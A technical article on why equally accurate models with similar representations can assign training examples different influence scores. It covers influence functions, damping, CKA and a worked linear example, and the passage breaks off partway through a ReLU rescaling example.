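# The Rashomon effect in influence functions: why models with the same predictions and similar representations can assign training examples different influence

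## Background: equally good models, influence scores and similar representations

Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a machine-learning model's output. One of the best known is the influence function, a formula from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Each score is computed for one trained model, but training on a fixed dataset can produce many different models that fit the data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Two such models can make the same predictions and have similar internal representations of their inputs, yet yield quite different lists of influential training examples. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, describe this problem in terms of repeated training, where an example can look critical after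 one run and irrelevant after the next.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions to deep neural networks, contains an early case. Koh and Liang built two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each animal. One was Inception v3, a pretrained image-recognition network, and they trained only its top layer. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, in a version that judges a new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from training images. They then computed the influence of every training image on each classifier's answer for a fish photograph that both got right.

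For the SVM, a training image's influence decreased with its pixel distance from the test photograph, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception, and both fish and dogs could help. Some of the training images that most helped the network recognise the test fish were dogs that looked nothing like it.

This shows that two models can give the same correct answer and still be influenced by different training examples. The difference is not very surprising here, because a deep network and an SVM working on raw pixels have little in common internally. It is harder to explain why influence scores would differ between two networks with the same design, the same training data and similar internal activity. Stating that problem precisely requires a definition of "equally good", a way to compute influence,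 and a measure of internal similarity.

### The Rashomon effect and the Rashomon set

The Rashomon effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into data analysis in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where he used it to mean that many different functions in one class reach about the same minimum error.

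Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Together they use fourteen variables, and only variable 8 appears in two of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who wanted to know which variables matter would get a different answer from each equation.

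Breiman saw the same thing in more flexible models. Removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a much larger study that D'Amour ran with colleagues on image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language models and clinical risk predictors. The versions of each model usually differed only in their initial weights. Their ordinary test scores were nearly identical, but their scores on "stress tests", such as accuracy on pixelated images, varied much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

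The models that count as equally good form a Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(\tau)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\tau\}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all networks of one architecture, and $\hat L(f)$ is the average training loss of model $f$. The model $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss in the class, and the analyst chooses the tolerance $\tau$. The set can include models from separate valleys of the loss, so it may not be one connected region.

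Other definitions compare models differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, and in their main version use expected loss over the whole population. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, put two models in the same set when they match, within chosen thresholds, on every performance measure the analyst cares about. This is close to what people do in practice with neural networks. For some simple model classes, a program can list the entire set. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, cites a count of more than 1,000 sparse decision trees within 1 per cent of the optimum on one dataset about criminal reoffending. Nobody can list the entire set for a deep network, so experimenters sample a few members by training with several seeds (the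 numbers that fix random choices such as initial weights and data order) and checking that the accuracies agree.

Parikh also distinguishes between causes of the effect, since a remedy for one may not work for another. More data reduces the multiplicity that comes from small or noisy samples, but it does not remove the multiplicity that comes from a non-convex loss, one whose surface has many separate valleys. Nor does it stop a training algorithm from ending in a different valley when its starting point changes.

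### Predictions, representations and explanations

Models in one Rashomon set have similar average loss but can still differ in their individual predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time could disagree on as many as 20 per cent of inputs, if they never make errors on the same input. Parikh lists two measures of predictive multiplicity. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which models in the set give conflicting predictions, and discrepancy is the largest disagreement between a reference model and any single member of the set. In work by Marx and colleagues that Parikh cites, the choice of model changed the classification of more than 10 per cent of individuals. So the puzzle about influence arises only when two equally accurate models also agree on the test example in question.

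Models with identical predictions may still differ in their internal computations. A network's representation of an input is the vector of activations that one of its layers produces for that input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) distinguish functional similarity, meaning similarity of outputs, from representational similarity, meaning similarity of these activations. Neither kind of similarity guarantees the other.

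Equally good models can also have different explanations. Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an input variable by dividing the loss after scrambling that variable by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. They report the lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set, and the range can be wide. On a credit-scoring dataset that Parikh describes, boosted trees relied on an external risk estimate, while a logistic regression of comparable accuracy relied on the applicant's revolving debt. Ganesh and colleagues call such cases explanation multiplicity, and their examples are mostly scores for input features. Influence scores are also explanations, but they are assigned to training examples instead of features.

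*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes three kinds of multiplicity: solution-space, measured by the size of the Rashomon set; predictive, measured from the predictions; and decision-basis, measured from the feature attributions. It varies initial weights, batch order and dropout separately to find out which kinds of multiplicity each one drives. It has no counterpart to representational similarity, which is what makes disagreement about influence surprising.

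### Deriving the influence function

Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Training seeks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta).$$

The derivation, as Koh and Liang give it, starts by adding a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z$. The optimum moves to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

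$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Next, expand this equation around the old optimum. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ be the shift in the parameters, and let $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ was itself a minimum. Products of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ are small enough to drop. What remains is $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and solving for the shift gives

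$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the effect of the example on the parameters. The chain rule turns it into an effect on the loss at a test example $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the original training loss, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The estimated change in test loss after removal is therefore $\frac1n\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

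Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, fitted to the data 2, 4, 6 and 12 with loss $\frac12(z-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 6, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 12 is $6-12=-6$, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts the mean by $-6/4=-1.5$. The true shift is $-2$, since the other three numbers average 4. For a test value of 10, the predicted rise in loss is 6 and the true rise is 10. The formula gets the sign right but underestimates the size, because removing one example out of four is not a small perturbation. In a model this simple, the gap nearly disappears with thousands of examples.

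Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so that a positive value marks an example whose extra weight raises the test loss. Many later papers drop it, and that is the more convenient choice here:

$$s(z,z_{\text{test}})=\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score now marks a helpful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language tasks and uses the same sign convention, so a positive score predicts that the model would be less confident if it were trained without the example. Each score is calculated for a particular test input, so the same training sentence can help one prediction and harm another.

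Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrain, the training loss barely rises, so the parameters move far and the example gets a high score. Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters, which is too many for a large network. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once per test example and then take its dot product with each training gradient.

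### What the derivation assumes, and damping

That argument also requires the gradient of the training loss to be zero at $\hat\theta$ and $H$ to be invertible. Koh and Liang ensure both by assuming that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum, where every eigenvalue of $H$ is positive. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies this assumption.

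Neural networks do not meet the assumptions of classical influence functions. Their loss has many minima, so there is no single optimum after removing a training example, and training often stops before it reaches any minimum. The Hessian at the stopping point can have zero eigenvalues, which make it impossible to invert, or negative ones, which mean that the point is not a minimum.

The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values. If $\lambda$ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of $H$, the damped matrix has an inverse. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small convolutional network whose training had not converged.

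Damping also changes the influence scores. Along a direction with eigenvalue $h$, the undamped formula multiplies a gradient's component by $1/h$ and the damped one by $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the multiplier falls only from 1 to about 0.99 when $h=1$, but from 10,000 to about 99 when $h=0.0001$. Damping therefore most strongly shrinks the components along directions that the data constrain least, which would otherwise dominate the scores. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) inverted the Hessian exactly in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* and found that the scores changed a lot after small changes in the damping constant.

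*Distributional Training Data Attribution* derives the same formula without assuming convexity, as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the training steps themselves. Researchers disagree about how well influence scores match real retraining in deep networks.

### Leave-one-out retraining and gradient similarity

Influence functions approximate the result of leave-one-out retraining. In this procedure, one trains a model on all the data and records its loss on a test example, then deletes one training example, trains again and records the new loss. The deleted example's influence is the second loss minus the first, so a positive number again means that the example was helpful. Karthikeyan and Søgaard specify that the second run keeps the same hyperparameters and random initial weights. Otherwise, the difference would mix the effect of the deletion with the effect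 of different initial weights.

The method is simple but takes a great deal of computation, since $n$ examples need $n$ extra training runs. Koh and Liang used it to check their predictions for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, where their assumptions hold. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

Gradient similarity goes the other way and gives up accuracy for speed. It leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, either by their dot product,

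$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

or by the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product has a plain meaning: to first order, and up to the step size, it is the drop in test loss after one step of gradient descent on $z$. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, which stops examples with a very high loss from filling the top of the list. Gradient similarity is also the limit of heavy damping. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $H$, the matrix $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is nearly $I/\lambda$, and the influence function ranks examples just as the dot product does.

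Including the Hessian can change influence scores substantially. Koh and Liang used a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training examples for a test image of a 7. Every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful when they left out the Hessian, but many of the harmful examples were 7s when they included it. So two attribution methods can contradict each other even on a single fixed model.

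### Measuring the similarity of representations

Individual neurons give no basis for comparing two networks, because neuron 12 in one has no special relation to neuron 12 in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the difficulty by comparing relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both models and collect the activations of one layer from each in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Subtract each column's mean. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product between every pair of inputs as the first network represents them, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA measures how well the two tables line up:

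$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the layers may have different widths. This is the linear version. A more general one replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most of their experiments. The measure is still in use: *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in models trained by reinforcement learning, writes out the same quantity with an explicit centring matrix.

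Some changes to a representation do not affect CKA. If $Q$ is orthogonal (a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the neurons), then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, so the table of dot products stays the same. Multiplying all activations by a positive constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Adding the same vector to every row has no effect because the centring removes it.

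A general invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others, does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that an index unaffected by all such maps cannot distinguish between two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and they point out that gradient descent is also sensitive to stretching. However, the next layer can undo a stretch exactly, so two networks that compute the same function can have a CKA below 1. The score can also stay high when representations differ, because it depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most.

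### Correlating two models' influence scores

The remaining tool compares influence itself. Karthikeyan and Søgaard set out the procedure clearly. Take two trained models, $A$ and $B$, and fix one test example. Compute the influence of every training example on that test example under model $A$, then do the same under model $B$. This produces two lists of equal length in the same order. Compute the correlation between them, repeat for every test example, and average the results. With training examples $z_i$ and test examples $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the influence correlation is

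$$\rho(A,B)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\operatorname{corr}_i\big(s_A(z_i,t_j),\,s_B(z_i,t_j)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{corr}_i$ runs over the training examples. An invented case with five training examples and one test example shows how low the number can go while both models give the same answer:

| Training example | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 |
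| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 |

Both lists contain the same five values, and their correlation is exactly zero. The first example is the most helpful for model $A$, while the most helpful for model $B$ is the fourth, which model $A$ scores as slightly harmful.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few extreme examples can determine the result. Spearman's uses ranks and gives the thousands of near-zero examples as much weight as the handful at the top. Multiplying all of one model's scores by a hundred changes neither coefficient, which is useful because the scale of gradients and Hessians varies from model to model. Karthikeyan and Søgaard add a third measure, the overlap between the top 10 per cent of examples in each list, on the grounds that people who use influence scores mostly look at the highest ones. Two unrelated lists would have an overlap of about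 10 per cent by chance.

Pooling all the scores before correlating them would let test examples with large gradients dominate, whereas computing a correlation for each test example and then averaging gives each one equal weight. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used two sets of handwritten characters, one with 1,000 training images and the other with about 800. They took 200 test images from each and averaged over the six possible pairs of four training runs. In one set of comparisons, the two networks had the same architecture, data and data order, and differed only in the seed for the initial weights. A seed baseline is the influence correlation between two runs of the same model that differ only in seed. It measures how much of the ranking is preserved despite that random difference.

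## Theory: what equal predictions and similar representations leave undetermined

Two models that make the same predictions can represent their inputs differently, because predictions constrain representations only loosely. Even when the usual measure rates their representations as similar, training examples can influence the two models differently, because that measure gives very little weight to some of the directions that matter most for influence.

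### From predictions to representations

Models that make different predictions must differ somewhere internally, as Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*. They use "representational multiplicity" for internal differences among equally accurate models.

They also tested whether such hidden differences matter. They trained small image classifiers with seven learning rates or batch sizes, several runs each, and selected the 1,000 test images on which the runs' predictions varied least. The amount of variation on those images did not indicate how much predictions varied on the full test set, but the dissimilarity of the representations, computed from the same images, was a good indicator. So models that agree on a sample can differ internally in ways that produce disagreement on other inputs.

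What if the models agree on every input? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), answer this for models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's final representation of the input, a vector of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector of the same length for each label $y$. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where the label is the next token.

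Nielsen and colleagues start from a known result about two such models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every label for every input. If one of them also satisfies a "diversity" condition (roughly, that its input vectors and its label vectors both span all $M$ dimensions), then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. The condition requires more labels than dimensions, so an image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer cannot meet it. Language models can easily meet it, since they have many more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens).

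Their new theorem concerns models with nearly equal predictions. They measure the difference between two models' predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs, which is zero only when the probabilities match. They prove that if there are at least $M+1$ labels, then for any positive tolerance there are two models whose KL divergence is below it but whose representations are far from linearly related.

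The proof builds such a pair of models. In the first, all the label vectors have the same length, and each input's representation is closest in angle to the vector of its predicted label, so the inputs form one cluster per label. The second model permutes the positions of the label vectors and moves each cluster with its label. Every input keeps its top prediction, but the clusters have different neighbours, so "cat" might be next to "dog" in one model and next to "ship" in the other. As the label vectors grow longer in both models, the top label's probability approaches 1 in each. The models then differ only in how they divide the shrinking remainder among the other labels, so the KL divergence goes to zero. Lengthening the label vectors doesn't change the input representations, so the best linear fit between the two models' representations remains just as bad.

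In a simulation of this construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label vectors grew from length 3 to length 18. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that equals 1 for any two linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

As a corollary, if each distinct input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both reach an arbitrarily small training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Tightening the tolerance $\tau$ therefore does not remove such pairs from the Rashomon set when the class of models is sufficiently flexible.

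The proof shows that these pairs exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them in networks with two-dimensional final representations, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The mechanism is the same as in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. The result is therefore better evidence about models with nearly equal loss than about models with nearly identical probabilities. A two-dimensional final representation is also unusual.

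Under a stricter definition of closeness, models with close predictions must have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels, so unlikely labels count as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. This bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

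Trained networks may do better than the guarantee. On a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 seeds at each of five widths, and the wider networks were closer to each other in both predictions and representations. Kornblith and colleagues had also found that wider networks have more similar representations. The theory here covers only the final representation, and extending it to earlier layers would need results that nobody has yet proved.

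### What a high CKA leaves out

Suppose that the representations do turn out to be similar, as measured by CKA. How much that implies about influence depends on which directions CKA counts. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the linear version in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together make up a representation:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i^A\lambda_j^B\,\langle \mathbf a_i,\mathbf b_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^B)^2}}.$$

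The number $\lambda_i^A$ is proportional to the variance of model $A$'s activations along its $i$-th component, and the unit vector $\mathbf a_i$ lists the inputs' positions along that component. The symbols for $B$ are defined the same way. Each match between components is weighted in proportion to the product of their variances. If a shared component has a tenth of the top component's variance in both models, a match on it gets a hundredth of the weight of a match on the top component.

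Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the consequence. Replace component $k$ of a representation with random noise of the same variance, and the CKA between the original and the altered version is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The loss in similarity grows with the square of the component's variance, so ruining a low-variance component barely reduces similarity. In another test, random noise was adjusted until its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. On one of the datasets, a decoder still read the task information less well from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings.

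Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), found the same weakness in CKA when they tested it on BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and had to delete 97 per cent of them before CKA measured a bigger change than retraining with a new seed causes. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge the sentiment of sentences had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible, passed the same threshold after about 85 per cent of the components were deleted.

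Two networks that differ only in their initial weights can have a high CKA even though most of their directions are not shared. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two such networks trained on CIFAR-10, the networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. In the final pooling layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

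CKA can also be too high for other reasons. Inputs that look alike tend to have similar activations in almost any network, at least in the early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), measured a first-layer CKA of 0.99 between two networks with randomised weights. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version scored only 0.95. After they subtracted the similarity already present in the inputs, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72, so the related networks now scored higher, as one would expect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a purely statistical problem: when neurons far outnumber inputs, the standard estimate approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices. A debiased version corrects this.

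CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, for a $k$-dimensional signal and $P$ inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicated or unequally scaled features can lower the score between representations that align exactly. For example, if two models represent the same two uncorrelated features of equal variance, but one has ten copies of the first, CKA falls from 1 to 0.77 even though the copies carry no new information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that they could often change the score considerably without changing what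 the model does.

This does not mean researchers should replace CKA with another similarity measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald et al., 2025) compared 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish models trained on different labels. No measure consistently ranked first. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models trained on graphs.

Of these criticisms, the one about small components matters most for influence. For a linear last layer trained with squared loss, the Hessian is $X^\top X/n$, where $X$ is the matrix of the $n$ training inputs' features. If the features have mean zero, the Hessian's eigenvalues are the variances of the representation along its principal components. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides each component by its variance, which amplifies the small components that CKA almost ignores.

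### A worked example with identical predictions

A small invented example makes the gap concrete. There are 32 training inputs. Every feature is a column of 16 plus ones and 16 minus ones, and every pair of columns is orthogonal. (Up to 31 such columns exist for 32 inputs.) Models $A$ and $B$ share one feature, $u$. Model $A$ also has nine private features $p_1,\dots,p_9$ multiplied by 0.3, and model $B$ has nine different ones, $q_1,\dots,q_9$, also multiplied by 0.3. The representations of input $i$ are therefore

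$$x_i^A=(u_i,\,0.3p_{1i},\dots,0.3p_{9i}),\qquad x_i^B=(u_i,\,0.3q_{1i},\dots,0.3q_{9i}).$$

The target is $y_i=u_i+r_i$, where each residual $r_i$ is either $+c$ or $-c$ and the column $r$ is orthogonal to all 19 features. Training adjusts only a linear last layer without a bias term, using the loss $\tfrac12(y-w^\top x)^2$.

The private features are uncorrelated with the target, so the best weights in either model are 1 for $u$ and 0 for every other feature. Both models therefore predict $u_i$ for every input and have the same residual $r_i$.

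**CKA.** The matrix $X^\top X$ is diagonal in each model, with one entry of 32 and nine entries of $32\times0.09$. In the product of one model's features with the other's, only the $u$–$u$ entry is not zero, and it is 32. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{32^2}{32^2\,(1+9\times0.09^2)}=\frac1{1.0729}=0.93.$$

This is high, even though the private features make up 45 per cent of the total variance (0.81 of 1.81). Angular Procrustes, which Cloos and colleagues found more sensitive to small components, gives about 0.37 for the same pair.

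**Influence scores.** The loss gradient for a training example is $-r_ix_i$, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.09. Take a new test input $t$ whose features have the same sizes as in training, with residual $r_t$. With damping $\lambda$, model $A$'s score for training example $i$ is

$$s_A(i,t)=r_ir_t\Big(\alpha\,u_iu_t+\beta\sum_{k=1}^9p_{ki}p_{kt}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac1{1+\lambda},\quad \beta=\frac{0.09}{0.09+\lambda}.$$

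The 0.09 in the numerator of $\beta$ comes from multiplying two features of scale 0.3. Model $B$'s score has the same form, with $q$ in place of $p$. Without damping, the inverse Hessian fully cancels the small scale of the private features, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 and each private feature counts as much as $u$.

**Influence correlation.** As $i$ runs over the training set, the columns $r_iu_i$, $r_ip_{ki}$ and $r_iq_{ki}$ all average zero and are mutually uncorrelated. Only the shared term contributes to the covariance between the models, while all ten terms contribute to the variance within each model. The correlation is

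$$\rho=\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+9\beta^2}.$$

It does not depend on $c$ or on the test input's signs, so the average over test inputs is the same number.

| Method | Weight on the shared feature | Weight on each private feature | Influence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, no damping | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Influence function, damping 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.80 |
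| Gradient dot product | 1 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

Suppose a training example matches the test input on $u$ and has a residual of the same sign. It also matches on seven of model $A$'s nine private features, but on only three of model $B$'s. In units of $c^2$, its undamped score is $1+7-2=6$ under $A$ and $1+3-6=-2$ under $B$, so it is scored as quite helpful under $A$ and harmful under $B$. The gradient dot product is 1.45 under $A$ and 0.73 under $B$, so by that measure the example looks helpful under both.

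Features with zero weight still affect influence. Their weight is zero because they are uncorrelated with the residual over all 32 examples. Removing one example creates a slight correlation, so refitting gives each private feature a small weight. The two models have different private features, so their predictions shift differently.

The disagreement would remain even if the influences were computed exactly. For least squares, the exact effect of deleting an example is the influence function's estimate divided by one minus the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the example affects its own fitted value. Here the leverage is $10/32$ for every example, so the true shift in a prediction is always about 1.45 times the estimate. If both last layers were retrained 32 times, leaving out one example each time, the shifts in their predictions would therefore also correlate at 0.10.

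More generally, with $k$ private features at scale $s$, the CKA is $1/(1+ks^4)$ and the undamped influence correlation is $1/(1+k)$. Shrinking $s$ therefore brings the CKA arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the influence correlation.

Models can also have similar influence despite a low CKA. Suppose instead that the single large feature is private and the models share the nine small ones, one of which determines the target. The predictions are again identical, and the undamped influence correlation is 0.90, but the CKA is only 0.07.

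The two ends of the table correspond to two familiar similarity measures. In this example, the correlation of gradient dot products equals the CKA, and the undamped correlation equals the mean squared canonical correlation, which counts all directions equally whatever their variance. When Kornblith and colleagues used each measure to find the corresponding layer in a network trained from different initial weights, CKA succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time and the mean squared canonical correlation only 10.6 per cent. CKA is therefore much better for matching layers across seeds, but it is, at least in this example, a poor guide to undamped influence.

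### How damping changes agreement

In the example, more damping always raises the correlation, up to 0.93 for the gradient dot product, because damping shrinks the low-variance directions most and the models do not share those directions. If the models shared their low-variance directions and differed in the others, damping would lower the correlation.

Influence estimates can agree more closely without being more accurate. In the example, the true effects of deletion correlate at 0.10 between the two models, so the estimates with damping of 1 agree much better than the true effects do. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found evidence in small image classifiers that low-curvature directions carry real information. They computed influence scores using only directions with curvature above a threshold. As they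 lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.00001, including more low-curvature directions, the scores predicted the results of real retraining better.

The solver can also add damping that the analyst did not choose. Many programs approximate the inverse Hessian product by repeating a simple update $J$ times with step size $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the $\alpha$ above). Wang and colleagues show that stopping early acts approximately like adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping constant. With a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps, this adds about 1. In the worked example, that would be enough to raise the correlation from 0.10 to above 0.8, even though the analyst had set the damping to zero. Two laboratories studying the same pair of models could therefore report very different agreement just because one ran the solver for longer.

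Damping can represent the finite length of training, and on this reading the higher figure is not merely an artefact. A damped score can describe how a short training run responds to an example, because gradient descent moves slowly along directions of low curvature and the run ends before it converges along them. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) shows that the response over $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ behaves roughly like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ along a direction of curvature $\sigma$, with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore corresponds to damping of 1 after ten steps and 0.1 after 100.

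Both points can hold because they concern different questions. In this example, the undamped score is the right one for predicting the effect of retraining to the exact optimum. Predicting the effect of a training run of a given length requires some damping, and the length of the run suggests how much. A damping constant chosen only to keep the inversion stable is not suited to either prediction. Experiments are needed to measure how stable the various estimators are across real training runs.

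### Rescaling a unit can reverse a ranking

Gradient similarity agreed well in the worked example, but it can change when the same network function is parameterized differently.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change exactly. The network computes the same function, but its gradients are different. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, write the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight as the activation entering that weight times the sensitivity of the output to the neuron the weight feeds into. Rescaling doubles the gradients of the outgoing weights, because the activation entering them doubles, and halves those of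 the incoming weights, because the output becomes half as sensitive to the unit.

Take the smallest possible network, $f(x)=v\max(0,w^\top x)$, with two inputs and a single hidden unit. In the original version $w=(1,0)$ and $v=1$. In the rescaled version $w=(2,0)$ and $v=0.5$. Both return the first input whenever it is positive. Let the test input be $(1,2)$ with residual $+1$, and consider two training examples:

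- Example 1 has input $(2,-1)$ and residual $+1$.
- Example 2 has input $(1,-3)$ and residual $-1$.

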